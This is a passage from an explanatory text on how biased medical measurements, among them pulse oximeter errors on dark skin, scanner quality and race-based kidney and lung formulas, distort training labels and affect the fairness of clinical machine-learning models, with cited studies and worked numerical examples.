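In symbols, R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared). A rough textbook version of the curve is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.6 means 95% and an R of 0.8 means 90%.

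Melanin, the pigment in skin, does not pulse with the heartbeat, so the division in step 2 would cancel the effect of skin colour if each LED emitted a single wavelength. But a red LED emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The light that gets through dark skin is therefore shifted slightly towards longer wavelengths, which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. As a result, R rises too little as oxygen falls. If R reaches only 0.72 instead of 0.8, the oximeter shows 92% for a patient whose saturation is 90%.

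Putcha and colleagues tested this on Hampshire pigs, which have dark and light patches of skin. Under the dark patches, the absorption of red light responded less to changes in oxygen. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, also attribute the bias to the broad band of light. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, readings from ordinary LED oximeters for dark-skinned and light-skinned people diverged as their oxygen fell. Readings from a prototype with lasers, which emit a much narrower band, hardly differed between the two groups.

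### Comparisons with arterial blood

Researchers measure the error in patients by comparing an oximeter reading with an arterial blood sample taken at about the same time. They usually report occult hypoxemia, or hidden low oxygen, which typically means an arterial saturation below 88% despite an acceptable oximeter reading.

The best-known figures come from a 2020 article by Sjoding and colleagues, which the teaching case *The Silent Saboteur* summarises. They looked at pulse oximeter readings of 92% to 96%. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, looked at readings of 88% and above from 87,971 hospital encounters in five US databases. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study by Henry and colleagues of 26,603 intensive care patients. *Association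 of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covers 9,023 pairs of measurements from 1,061 children.

| Hidden low oxygen | White | Black | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues, in *The Silent Saboteur* | 3.6% | 11.7% | |
| Wong and colleagues | 4.9% | 6.8% | Hispanic 6.0%, Asian 4.8% |
| Henry and colleagues, in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* | 3.6% | 6.2% | Asian and American Indian 6.6% |
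| *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* | 5.8% | 9.6% | |

Pulse oximeters consistently miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients, although the size of the gap varies a lot. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the gap outside intensive care too, on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. It also found that, even when an earlier oximeter reading had closely matched a blood measurement, the next normal reading was less reliable for Black patients than for white patients.

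These percentages are shares of acceptable-looking readings, not of patients with low oxygen. Like the accuracy of the "No Finding" labels on chest X-rays, they depend on how common the condition is in each group, so they do not give the label's error rate. To find the label's sensitivity, researchers must measure what share of patients with low arterial oxygen the oximeter detected.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip oximeters that the English health service had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. They collected 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 ventilated patients in 24 intensive care units. They measured the colour of each patient's hand with a spectrophotometer, whereas most earlier studies had used race as a stand-in for skin colour.

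On average, readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the device. The effect on missed cases was much larger. When arterial saturation was 92% or less, the oximeter showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. The health service had told patients at home to seek help at 94% or below, so none of these readings would have prompted a call. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

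The ranges also show that the choice of device matters, since the best oximeter missed fewer cases on dark skin than the worst one did on light skin. If hospitals that serve different groups buy different oximeters, their labels could be biased even if skin colour had no effect on the readings. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* criticises nearly all the hospital studies for pooling readings from several manufacturers. Readers can learn little about any one device from a pooled figure, but it is still the relevant figure for a developer whose database contains the same mix of devices.

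Martin and colleagues avoided that problem, but they did not evaluate the bedside monitors that supply most readings in hospital databases. All of these studies also include only patients who had an arterial sample. In the data that Wong and colleagues used, staff took a sample in 5.6% of encounters with white patients, 3.4% with Asian patients, 2.8% with Black patients and 1.9% with Hispanic patients. Measurement errors could be larger or smaller in the patients without a sample.

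Some of the missed patients are seriously ill. Wong and colleagues found that patients with hidden low oxygen died in hospital more often than other patients of the same race in the study: 20.6% versus 14.7% among Black patients, and 26.1% versus 15.0% among white patients. That doesn't prove that the faulty readings caused deaths. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence on unequal clinical harm insufficient for firm conclusions.

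### From a reading to a label

An error of one point in a saturation reading matters a great deal when someone converts the reading into a yes-or-no label, because many patients have values close to the cut-off. The same error hardly matters to a researcher who wants the ward's average.

Suppose the true outcome in the running example is an arterial saturation of 92% or less, and the label is an oximeter reading of 92% or less. In each group, 200 patients have low oxygen, and 80 of them are at exactly 92%. In group A, the oximeter reads one point too high for a quarter of patients at each saturation level and correctly for the rest. In group B, it reads one point too high for everyone.

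| Arterial saturation | Patients in each group | Labeled low in group A | Labeled low in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| 91% or less | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| All with low oxygen | 200 | 180 | 120 |

The average error differs by 0.75 points between the groups, within the range Martin and colleagues measured. Label sensitivity is 90% in group A and 60% in group B, a difference of 30 points.

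Raising the cut-off to 93% for everyone would catch all 200 patients in both groups, but it would bias the labels of healthy patients instead. If 100 people in each group have a true saturation of 93%, the oximeter reads 93% for 75 of them in group A, who would be falsely labelled as having low oxygen. It reads 94% for all 100 in group B, so none of them would be mislabelled. The lower false alarm rate on dark skin in the English study fits this pattern. Using a different cut-off for each race would not fully solve the problem either, because people of the same race differ widely in skin colour.

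Putcha and colleagues note that Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, uses a saturation cut-off of 88% to decide who qualifies for oxygen at home, and accepts an oximeter reading as evidence. A dataset that uses home oxygen as its label for severe lung disease therefore inherits the oximeter's errors, even if it contains no oximeter readings.

Organ-failure scores also have cut-offs, so a small oximeter error can change a patient's label. The SOFA score, which is part of the Sepsis-3 definition, grades lung function by the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. When there is no arterial sample, researchers often divide the oximeter reading by that fraction instead. One common conversion gives two points for a ratio below 357 and one point for a ratio from 357 up to 512. Take a patient with a suspected infection,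 no previous organ problems and a true saturation of 89%, who is breathing 25% oxygen. The correct ratio is 89 / 0.25 = 356, which gives two points, enough for a sepsis label. If the oximeter shows 90%, the ratio is 360, and the patient gets one point and is recorded as not having sepsis.

A falsely reassuring reading may also make the doctor less likely to take arterial blood. This could contribute to the racial gap in arterial sampling, but Wong and colleagues did not establish the gap's cause. When the arterial measurement is missing, some datasets score the lungs as healthy.

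An oximeter that overstates blood oxygen can also make a patient's heart look weaker than it is, because its readings are used to calculate the heart's output. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Ketcham and colleagues in which oximeter readings made this output look too low in Black patients. The formula divides the body's oxygen use by the difference in oxygen between arterial and venous blood. If the true saturations are 90% and 60%, the difference is 30 points. If the oximeter shows 93% instead of 90%, the difference becomes 33 points and the calculated output is 9% too low. The same device could therefore lead to missed lung failure and false diagnoses of heart failure in one group.

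### The oximeter as an input

Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, measured how these errors affect a model's predictions. The oximeter supplied an input rather than the label, so this is a case of feature bias. They used 163,396 pairs of nearly simultaneous oximeter and arterial measurements from 34,252 US intensive care patients. They trained models to predict death in hospital, lung failure in the next 24 hours, and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score. For each task, they trained two models that differed only in whether the oxygen saturation came from the oximeter or the arterial measurement.

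Among patients whose oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the model's sensitivity for death was 0.63 with arterial values and 0.59 with oximeter readings. The model therefore missed about 40 more of every 1,000 measurements from patients who later died when it used oximeter readings.

Some of this follows directly from how the researchers chose the subgroup. In these patients the arterial value is always lower than the oximeter's, so a model given the arterial value will tend to predict more deaths and identify more of the patients who die. It will also raise more false alarms, and accuracy in this subgroup was higher with the oximeter. The AUC often differed only marginally. The experiment shows that an inflated reading makes a model underestimate the patient's risk of death, as it might a doctor, but it is weaker evidence that arterial values make the model better overall.

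The difference for Black patients was not statistically significant. Hidden low oxygen was more common among Black patients than white patients (3.8% against 2.8%), but more than 96% of Black patients did not have it, so an average over the whole group would dilute any effect. Both models also used other signs of lung failure as inputs, which may have compensated for a bad reading. Asian patients had a significant drop on one measure of performance, from 0.55 to 0.51. I would not put much weight on that result, because there were only 605 Asian patients and so many combinations of group, task and measure. Martins and colleagues found no systematic pattern across the other groups.

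Martins and colleagues suggest testing forehead thermometers in the same way. These thermometers sense infrared light and also seem to be less accurate for some racial groups. Many case definitions include fever, so a thermometer that misses a fever could cause errors in labels as well as inputs.

### The oximeter as the label

A wireless oxygen monitor is a clearer case of a device supplying the label. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that tracks people's oxygen during sleep without attaching anything to them. It bounces weak radio signals off the sleeper, works out the breathing pattern, and uses a neural network to estimate oxygen from that pattern. The network was trained on three collections of sleep studies, with about 48,000 hours of data from 5,765 people. Participants wore a breathing belt and a pulse oximeter,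 and the oximeter's readings were the labels. On radio recordings of 32 other people, the network's estimates differed from the oximeter's readings by 1.3 percentage points on average.

He et al. knew about oximeters' problem with dark skin and compared Black and white participants. The oximeter readings were higher on average for Black participants, while the network's estimates differed less between the two groups. They concluded that estimating oxygen from breathing corrects or reduces the oximeter's bias.

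This may be partly right, but similar averages don't prove that the estimates are accurate. A simplified model might predict the average label for each breathing pattern, with breathing unrelated to skin colour. If the oximeter reads 2 points too high for Black sleepers and correctly for white sleepers, and a fifth of the sleepers are Black, the model's estimates will be 0.4 points too high for everyone. The gap between the groups disappears because the error falls from 2 points to 0.4 for Black sleepers and rises from 0 to 0.4 for white sleepers. The gap would also disappear if the model smoothed away a real difference in oxygen. Only arterial samples could distinguish these explanations, and the study had none.

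Using oximeter readings as labels also distorts the test of the network's accuracy. If a Black sleeper's true saturation is 90% and the oximeter shows 92%, the test counts a correct estimate of 90% as a 2-point error. He and colleagues designed the network so that it could adjust its estimates using characteristics such as sex or race, but they used only sex and the stage of sleep. If they had added race, the network could have learned to reproduce the oximeter's bias, and its measured accuracy would probably have improved.

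Two of the three collections have since given more direct evidence of biased labels. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during the night. Clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows an oxygen drop of at least 4%. Among disturbances visible in the airflow, the share meeting this rule was 21% lower for Black than for white participants in one collection and 20% lower in the other.

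A gap of this size can change a diagnosis. Suppose two people each have 20 disturbances an hour, and the oximeter confirms 75% of them in one person and 60% in the other. The first person scores 15, the usual threshold for moderate sleep apnea, and the second scores 12, which counts as mild.

The physics of the oximeter would explain the racial gap in oxygen-based severity scores, since dark skin blunts the signal from a fall in oxygen. But the same breathing disturbance might lower oxygen less in some people for other reasons, and the study compared the oximeter with airflow and heart rate rather than arterial blood. The heart-rate results favour measurement error. Severity scores based on heart rate showed no comparable gap, and in Black participants they were associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either.

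### Regulation in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation and other factors can make oximeters less accurate. It then held two meetings of outside experts, published a discussion paper, and issued draft guidance in January 2025 to replace recommendations from 2013, according to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA asks manufacturers in the draft to test medical oximeters across the range of skin pigmentation. The FDA also recommends a prominent statement on devices that have performed comparably across that range. These recommendations are non-binding.

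The guidance was still unfinished in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had put its completion on the second-tier list for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency publishes second-tier documents only as resources permit, according to its description of the previous year's lists in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*.

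Two manufacturers have announced FDA clearance for new devices without waiting for the final version. 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse* describes a system that Medtronic designed to be more consistent across skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a new Philips sensor. Both are company claims. The Philips figure is a root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. If it covers all patients together, it could hide a difference between skin tones, because errors of 1.0% in half the patients and 2.0% in the other half would also give about 1.6%.

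Better oximeters will not change the readings already in hospital databases. For some years, new datasets will mix readings from old and new devices, and a developer can separate them only if the hospital recorded which device took each reading.

### Scanners and missed lesions

The quality of a medical image often depends on the hospital. An MRI scanner with a stronger magnetic field, such as 3 tesla instead of 1.5, picks up more signal and can show finer detail. Older CT scanners often produce thicker slices, so a 3-millimetre nodule inside a 5-millimetre slice blends into the lung around it. Ultrasound depends heavily on the operator, who moves the probe by hand and chooses which pictures to save, so a lesion the operator never finds won't be in the saved pictures. The patient's body also affects the image. Ultrasound images are often poorer in heavier patients, and dense breast tissue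 can hide a tumour on a mammogram.

If a lesion is too faint on a scan for the radiologist to see, the report doesn't mention it and the scan is labelled negative, just as it is when the radiologist overlooks a visible tumour. If one group of patients goes to hospitals with older equipment more often, the labels will miss more of that group's disease.

This problem resembles the one in pooled data from hospitals with different diagnostic rules, but is harder to fix. To correct the labels, the hospital would need another scan on a better machine, a biopsy, or enough follow-up to see whether the disease appears later. A shared definition would not help, nor would asking three more radiologists to read the same image.

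Images can also differ between hospitals while the labels stay correct. Two scanners may produce different contrast or background noise without hiding any disease, and a model trained on images from one may then do badly on images from the other. This is a problem with the inputs, which developers can address by adding images from more scanners or adjusting the images to look more alike. Neither change would correct a label that is wrong because a lesion was missed.

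When a device produces poor images, the source of the label often determines whether the labels are wrong too. Suppose a blurred scan hides a small tumour. A label taken from the radiologist's report will be wrong, but if the label comes from a biopsy that the patient had anyway, it will be right and the model will only have a difficult image to learn from. A developer who sees only that the model performs worse at one hospital cannot tell which problem is the cause. The model may even appear to perform well at a hospital with wrong labels, because it misses the same faint lesions as the radiologists.

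Few studies appear to have measured the whole chain from scanner quality to unequal label errors between groups of patients. Researchers have simulated label errors that depend on the scanner's manufacturer, but a simulation cannot show how common such errors are. Measuring them would ideally involve scanning the same patients on both good and poor equipment, which is expensive and, for X-rays and CT, exposes patients to extra radiation. Oximeters are much easier to check because many intensive care patients already have a tube in an artery for blood samples.

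### Formulas between the reading and the diagnosis

Even an accurate reading can lead to a biased label if a formula converts it into a diagnosis. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter too slowly. A widely used equation from 2009 combined creatinine with age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

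Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine. If the white patient's estimated kidney function is 55, the Black patient's is 55 × 1.159 = 64. A value below 60 for three months is enough for a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, so only the white patient can qualify on this measure. In advanced disease, the multiplier also raised an estimate of 18 to 21, and US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant only at 20 or below.

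Whether the multiplier biased the label depends on the patients' true kidney function, which doctors can measure more directly by injecting a substance and timing how fast the kidneys clear it. The equation's developers added the multiplier because, in their data, Black participants had higher measured kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. A group average can still be badly wrong for a particular patient, and race is a social category that is weak evidence about any one person's body.

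A 2021 revision of the equation dropped race. On average, it slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in others, so it reduces missed disease among Black patients but produces some false positives. If measured function is the true outcome, removing race therefore changed the direction of the label bias but did not eliminate it. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the difference between the groups.

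Because the equation changed, a dataset that spans 2021 may give different labels to two Black patients with identical blood results if one came to the hospital a few years after the other. Developers can easily fix this if the database stores the creatinine value, by applying one equation to all the records. They can't correct a missed lesion or an inflated oximeter reading this way, because the correct value was never in the database.

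A spirometer tests lung function by measuring how much air a person can blow out in one second, and software compares this with the amount expected for someone of the same age, height and sex. For decades, US laboratories also lowered the expected amount for Black patients, often by 10% to 15%. Suppose the expected amount is 4.0 litres before any reduction and a Black patient blows out 3.0. That is 75% of the expected amount, below the common rule-of-thumb limit of 80%. A 15% reduction lowers the expected amount to 3.4 litres, so the same 3.0 litres is now 88% of it, and the label changes from impaired to normal.

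In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended reference values that do not use race. Clinicians can agree that a patient's lung measurement is 3.0 litres and still disagree about what to compare it with. Lower average lung function among Black Americans may partly reflect pollution, poverty and other harmful conditions, and a race-specific standard treats the effects of those conditions as normal. A common standard also has drawbacks. More Black patients may qualify for treatment or disability payments, but some may lose access to lung surgery or to jobs that require a normal test result. No test can show what a person's lung function should have been, in the way that an arterial blood sample can check a pulse oximeter reading. Researchers can check which standard better predicts symptoms or death, but they first have to decide what the label "impaired" should mean.

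## How a model learns label errors

A model trained on labels estimates each patient's chance of having the label. When illness goes unrecorded because a doctor or device missed it or no test was done, that chance is lower than the patient's risk of being ill. A short calculation gives the size of this gap for an ideal model, which has unlimited data and can learn any pattern.

### The score of an ideal model

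Take all the patients who share the same inputs, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and write x for those inputs. Suppose the label never marks a healthy patient as ill. A patient then has the label only if the patient is ill and the record caught the illness:

P(L = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x) × P(L = 1 | Y = 1, x)

In words:

ideal score = true risk × label sensitivity for that kind of patient

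*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) reviews methods for data of this type, in which every labeled patient is ill but an unlabeled patient may be ill or healthy. If label sensitivity is the same for everyone, every score is too low by the same proportion, and the model still ranks patients correctly. But Bekker and Davis note that an ill person's chance of seeing a doctor depends on socioeconomic status and the severity of the symptoms. When label sensitivity varies like this, the ranking can be wrong too. In the running example, the label catches 90% of ill patients in group A and 60% in group B. A patient in group B with a true risk of 50% scores 30%, while a patient in group A with a true risk of 40% scores 36%, so the model ranks the patient in group A higher despite the lower true risk.

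Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula, which allows for false positives:

ideal score = true risk × label sensitivity + (1 − true risk) × (1 − label specificity)

The earlier equation for recorded rates also gives the model's score for one kind of patient. Suppose label sensitivity is 60% and label specificity is 95%. A patient with a true risk of 50% scores 30% + 2.5% = 32.5%, which is too low. A patient with a true risk of 2% scores 1.2% + 4.9% = 6.1%, about three times the true risk. The score matches the true risk only when that risk is about 11%. The same label can therefore lead doctors to undertreat patients at high risk and order needless tests for patients at low risk.

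Menon and colleagues also prove that some kinds of error do little harm if there is enough data. For example, if the label is wrong equally often for ill and healthy patients with the same inputs, and less than half the time, an ideal model will still put every patient on the correct side of a 50% threshold. This is not guaranteed for other thresholds. If 20% of labels are wrong among both ill and healthy patients, the model gives a patient with a true risk of 38% a score of 42.8%, and the patient would wrongly receive a treatment meant for risks above 40%. The guarantee is of limited use in medicine, because few treatment thresholds are exactly 50% and many labels mark ill patients as healthy much more often than they mark healthy patients as ill.

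### The same patient in two groups

In the running example, if the inputs reveal the patient's group, the ideal score for a patient with a true risk of 50% is 0.50 × 0.90 = 45% in group A and 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% in group B. If the inputs reveal nothing about the group, and the groups are otherwise alike, the model learns from one mixed population in which the label correctly identifies 75% of ill patients. The score is then 0.50 × 0.75 = 37.5% in both groups.

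Separability is how well a model can tell from its inputs which group a patient belongs to. In most real data, the inputs only partly reveal the group. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) show that the ideal score is an average of the groups' scores, each weighted by the chance that a patient with those inputs belongs to that group. For example, if the score is 30% for group B and 45% for the other group, and the inputs suggest an 80% chance that the patient is in group B, the ideal score is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 45% = 33%.

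These differences matter once a hospital sets a threshold. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a score above 40%, and each group contains the following patients:

| Patients in each group | Truly ill | True risk | Score in A if separable | Score in B if separable | Score in both if not separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 72% | 48% | 60% |
| 160 | 80 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 37.5% |
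| 740 | 40 | 5% | 5% | 3% | 4% |

With correct labels, doctors would treat the patients in the top two rows, who include 160 of the 200 ill patients in each group. If the model can separate the groups, doctors treat 160 ill patients in group A but only 80 in group B. If it cannot, they treat 80 in each, which leaves 80 more ill patients in group A untreated without helping group B. In that case, an auditor who compared the model's sensitivity in the two groups would find no difference, even with every patient's true outcome available.

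The result depends on the threshold. At 35%, a model that could not separate the groups would flag the second-row patients in both groups, which would help group B without harming group A.

The 40% threshold on predicted risk corresponds to a true risk of 44% in group A (0.40 / 0.90) and 67% in group B (0.40 / 0.60), or 53% for everyone if the model cannot separate the groups. Developers could correct for this by dividing predicted risk by label sensitivity, but they seldom know the sensitivities.

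### Removing the group from the inputs

A developer might try to prevent this by removing race or sex from the inputs. Medical societies have removed race from the kidney and lung formulas described earlier. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), they have also removed it from calculations of cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and osteoporotic fractures because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much for underserved groups.

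Removing the group variable hides the group only if the other inputs do not reveal it. The inputs to a three-variable formula may reveal little, but images, notes and monitor data can reveal much more. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) matched 844 Black and 844 white intensive care patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. They then trained models to predict race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The best model had an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

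Pulse oximeter readings were the most informative input. Without blood pressure as an input, the AUC was 0.72 when oxygen saturation came from the oximeter and 0.60 when it came from arterial measurements. An oximeter that is less accurate on dark skin can therefore both bias a label and give a model the information to learn that bias.

Written notes can also reveal race. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and Cato (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes. Models could still identify the patients' race, although human experts could not. In a simulation, models trained on the edited notes still reproduced biased treatment decisions.

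*Reading Race* (2021) found that models could recognise race in medical images even after filtering had removed every structure a radiologist could identify. Hiding race required degrading the images so badly that they would often have been useless for diagnosis.

Removing race from a model's inputs can still help somewhat. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) compared two models trained on 376,211 emergency visits in Boston, one with race and one without. Among patients whom the hospital admitted, the model with race identified 65% of white patients and 43% of Black patients. The model without race identified 65% and 54%, so the gap fell by about half, and overall accuracy stayed at 77%.

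The theory predicts a partial improvement when the other inputs contain some of the same information. But this experiment does not establish that the labels were biased. Licoppe and colleagues scored both models against recorded admissions, which may not match patients' needs. Doctors also admitted 43% of white patients and 29% of Black patients. Even if every label is correct, a model with one threshold usually identifies a smaller share of cases in a group where cases are rarer.

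### Testing the effect of separability

Jones and colleagues tested their theory on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin and retinas. They first measured separability by training models to identify each patient's group. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. For race in chest X-rays, it was 0.94 to 0.95.

The researchers then relabeled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. For each of 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, they trained ten models on these biased labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all against the original labels. Where the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, the biased labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Where it was higher, accuracy fell more in the mislabeled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

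The theory predicts that low separability spreads the damage over both groups, but there was no clear damage in either. Jones and colleagues point out that the wrong labels were a small share of the data. If the groups are the same size, labels that miss 25% of the cases in one group have an overall sensitivity of 87.5%. A 50% threshold then corresponds to a true risk of 57%, and probably few patients have a risk between 50% and 57%. If the model can identify the mislabeled group, the same threshold corresponds to a true risk of 67% in that group.

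Biased labels also seem to make models rely more on group membership. Jones and colleagues examined the features their models had learned and found that, in models trained on biased labels, the features contained more information about the group when the images did too. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship of this kind. This makes sense because information about the group helps a model predict a biased label even if it doesn't help predict the disease.

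Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, also found that when a model learns to outline objects in images, distorting the training outlines for one group makes the groups easier to tell apart in the model's features. Biased outlines can also widen an existing gap between groups. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), training on machine-made outlines widened the gap between age groups by 66%.

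### Mammograms from three manufacturers

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, studied how the effect of label bias depends on a group's size as well as its separability. They used 192,090 mammograms from Emory, a US hospital system, and trained models to tell dense from less dense breast tissue. Radiologists grade density from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense). The researchers counted grades C and D as dense, and balanced the dataset so that half the images were dense.

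The researchers grouped the images by the maker of the mammography machine: Hologic (89.0% of the images), GE (8.3%) and Fujifilm (2.7%). A model could identify the maker perfectly (AUC 1.00). For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which a model could not tell apart (AUC 0.50).

In each experiment, the researchers chose one group and relabeled 30% of its patients in category C as not dense. They left category D alone because a radiologist is more likely to confuse B with C than to mistake very dense tissue for fatty tissue. All images of a relabeled patient received the wrong label.

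After training, they set a single threshold for all images so that the model would flag 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set, a separate part of the data used for tuning. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels biased in the same way as the training labels. They always measured final performance against the correct labels. The table shows the model's sensitivity, here the share of dense images it flagged.

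| Mislabeled group | Labels used to set the threshold | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| Fujifilm | Biased | 0.728 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| GE | Correct | 0.941 | 0.780 | 0.914 |
| GE | Biased | 0.931 | 0.726 | 0.901 |
| Hologic | Correct | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Hologic | Biased | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.518 |

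When the researchers mislabeled a small group, the errors harmed almost only that group, and correct validation labels hardly helped. Hologic images largely determine the threshold because there are so many of them. If only the GE images are mislabeled, their scores fall but the threshold barely moves, so the model misses more dense GE images.

When the model was trained on mislabeled Hologic images but validated with correct labels, the threshold fell along with the scores, and sensitivity for Hologic was 0.898, close to normal. When the validation labels were also biased, sensitivity was 0.518.

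A biased validation set makes some of the model's correct answers count as false positives. About 23,000 dense Hologic images in the whole dataset would be wrongly recorded as not dense, making up 19% of all images with that label. If the model correctly flagged 90% of them, the apparent false positive rate would be at least 17%. To bring it down to 10%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the model missed about half of these images, and it would then also miss about half of the correctly labeled dense images. The developer would believe the model had a false positive rate of 10%, but the true rate for Hologic images was 1.2%.

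By contrast, mislabeling one of the three random groups left the model's sensitivity at about 0.91 in all three when the threshold came from correct labels, and reduced it to about 0.83 in all three when the threshold came from biased labels. Comparing the groups would not have revealed the problem in either case.

The results for Hologic also depart from the theory, because the features of dense images from all three manufacturers shifted towards those of non-dense images. An ideal model that could identify the manufacturer would have learned the wrong labels only for Hologic. Stanley and colleagues suggest that wrong labels were so common in training that the model associated them with the whole dataset. Separability therefore indicates what a model could learn about each group, but a real model may still apply the majority's errors to everyone.

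The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of separability, because the random groups also differed in size from the manufacturer groups. Each random group contained a third of the images, and no manufacturer had a share close to that. Stanley and colleagues tested only one error rate, in one direction. They grouped images by the machine's manufacturer, so they do not know whether the same pattern would hold for patients grouped by race or income.

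### Missing patients and mislabeled patients

When a model performs worse for one group, developers often collect more data from that group. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the harm from too few people from a group with the harm from wrong labels. They used seven datasets, two of them medical, and excluded group membership from the inputs. In some experiments they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative. They did not alter the test data.

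The medical datasets were chest X-rays, where the disadvantaged group was women, and skin photographs, where it was people with very dark skin. The table shows model sensitivity.

| Change to the disadvantaged group's training data | X-rays, women | X-rays, men | Very dark skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Remove the whole group | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
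| Mislabel 20% of its positives | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Mislabel 80% of its positives | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Mislabel all its positives | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that research overemphasises underrepresentation and that label bias is more serious. The bottom row is an extreme case that a real dataset is unlikely to match. The comparison with 20% is more useful because some of the label errors described earlier are at least that common. For women's X-rays, mislabelling 20% of the positives did about as much harm as leaving all women out of the training data.

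Adding badly labeled patients can be worse than adding none. In the running example, a model trained only on group A would give patients with a true risk of 50% a score of 45% in both groups, so doctors using the 40% threshold would treat them all. If the developer adds group B with its own labels and the model can separate the groups, the score for these patients in group B falls to 30%, and doctors would no longer treat them.

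This holds only if the disease looks the same in both groups. If women and men have different heart attack symptoms, a model trained only on men may miss many heart attacks in women.

The direct evidence for leaving a group out of training is weak, particularly in medicine. With 20% of positives mislabeled, removing the group reduced the gap in model sensitivity in six of eight comparisons. The reduction was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs in only one of these, which concerned income and marital status. The gap shrank by 5 percentage points, give or take 8, for skin photographs and grew by 3 for chest X-rays. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labeled data from disadvantaged groups for testing models, where it is likely to be more useful than in training.

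The experiments also support the theory of separability. A model could identify sex from the chest X-rays almost perfectly, and wrong labels for women caused a wide gap between the sexes. Race was much harder to predict in a dataset on criminal reoffending (AUC 0.69). When the researchers mislabeled all the Black defendants who had not reoffended, model sensitivity fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. The gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, although the model now missed most positive cases in both groups. In a dataset on income, removing the inputs most closely related to gender weakened the effect of wrong labels on the gap between men and women.

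### When more data helps

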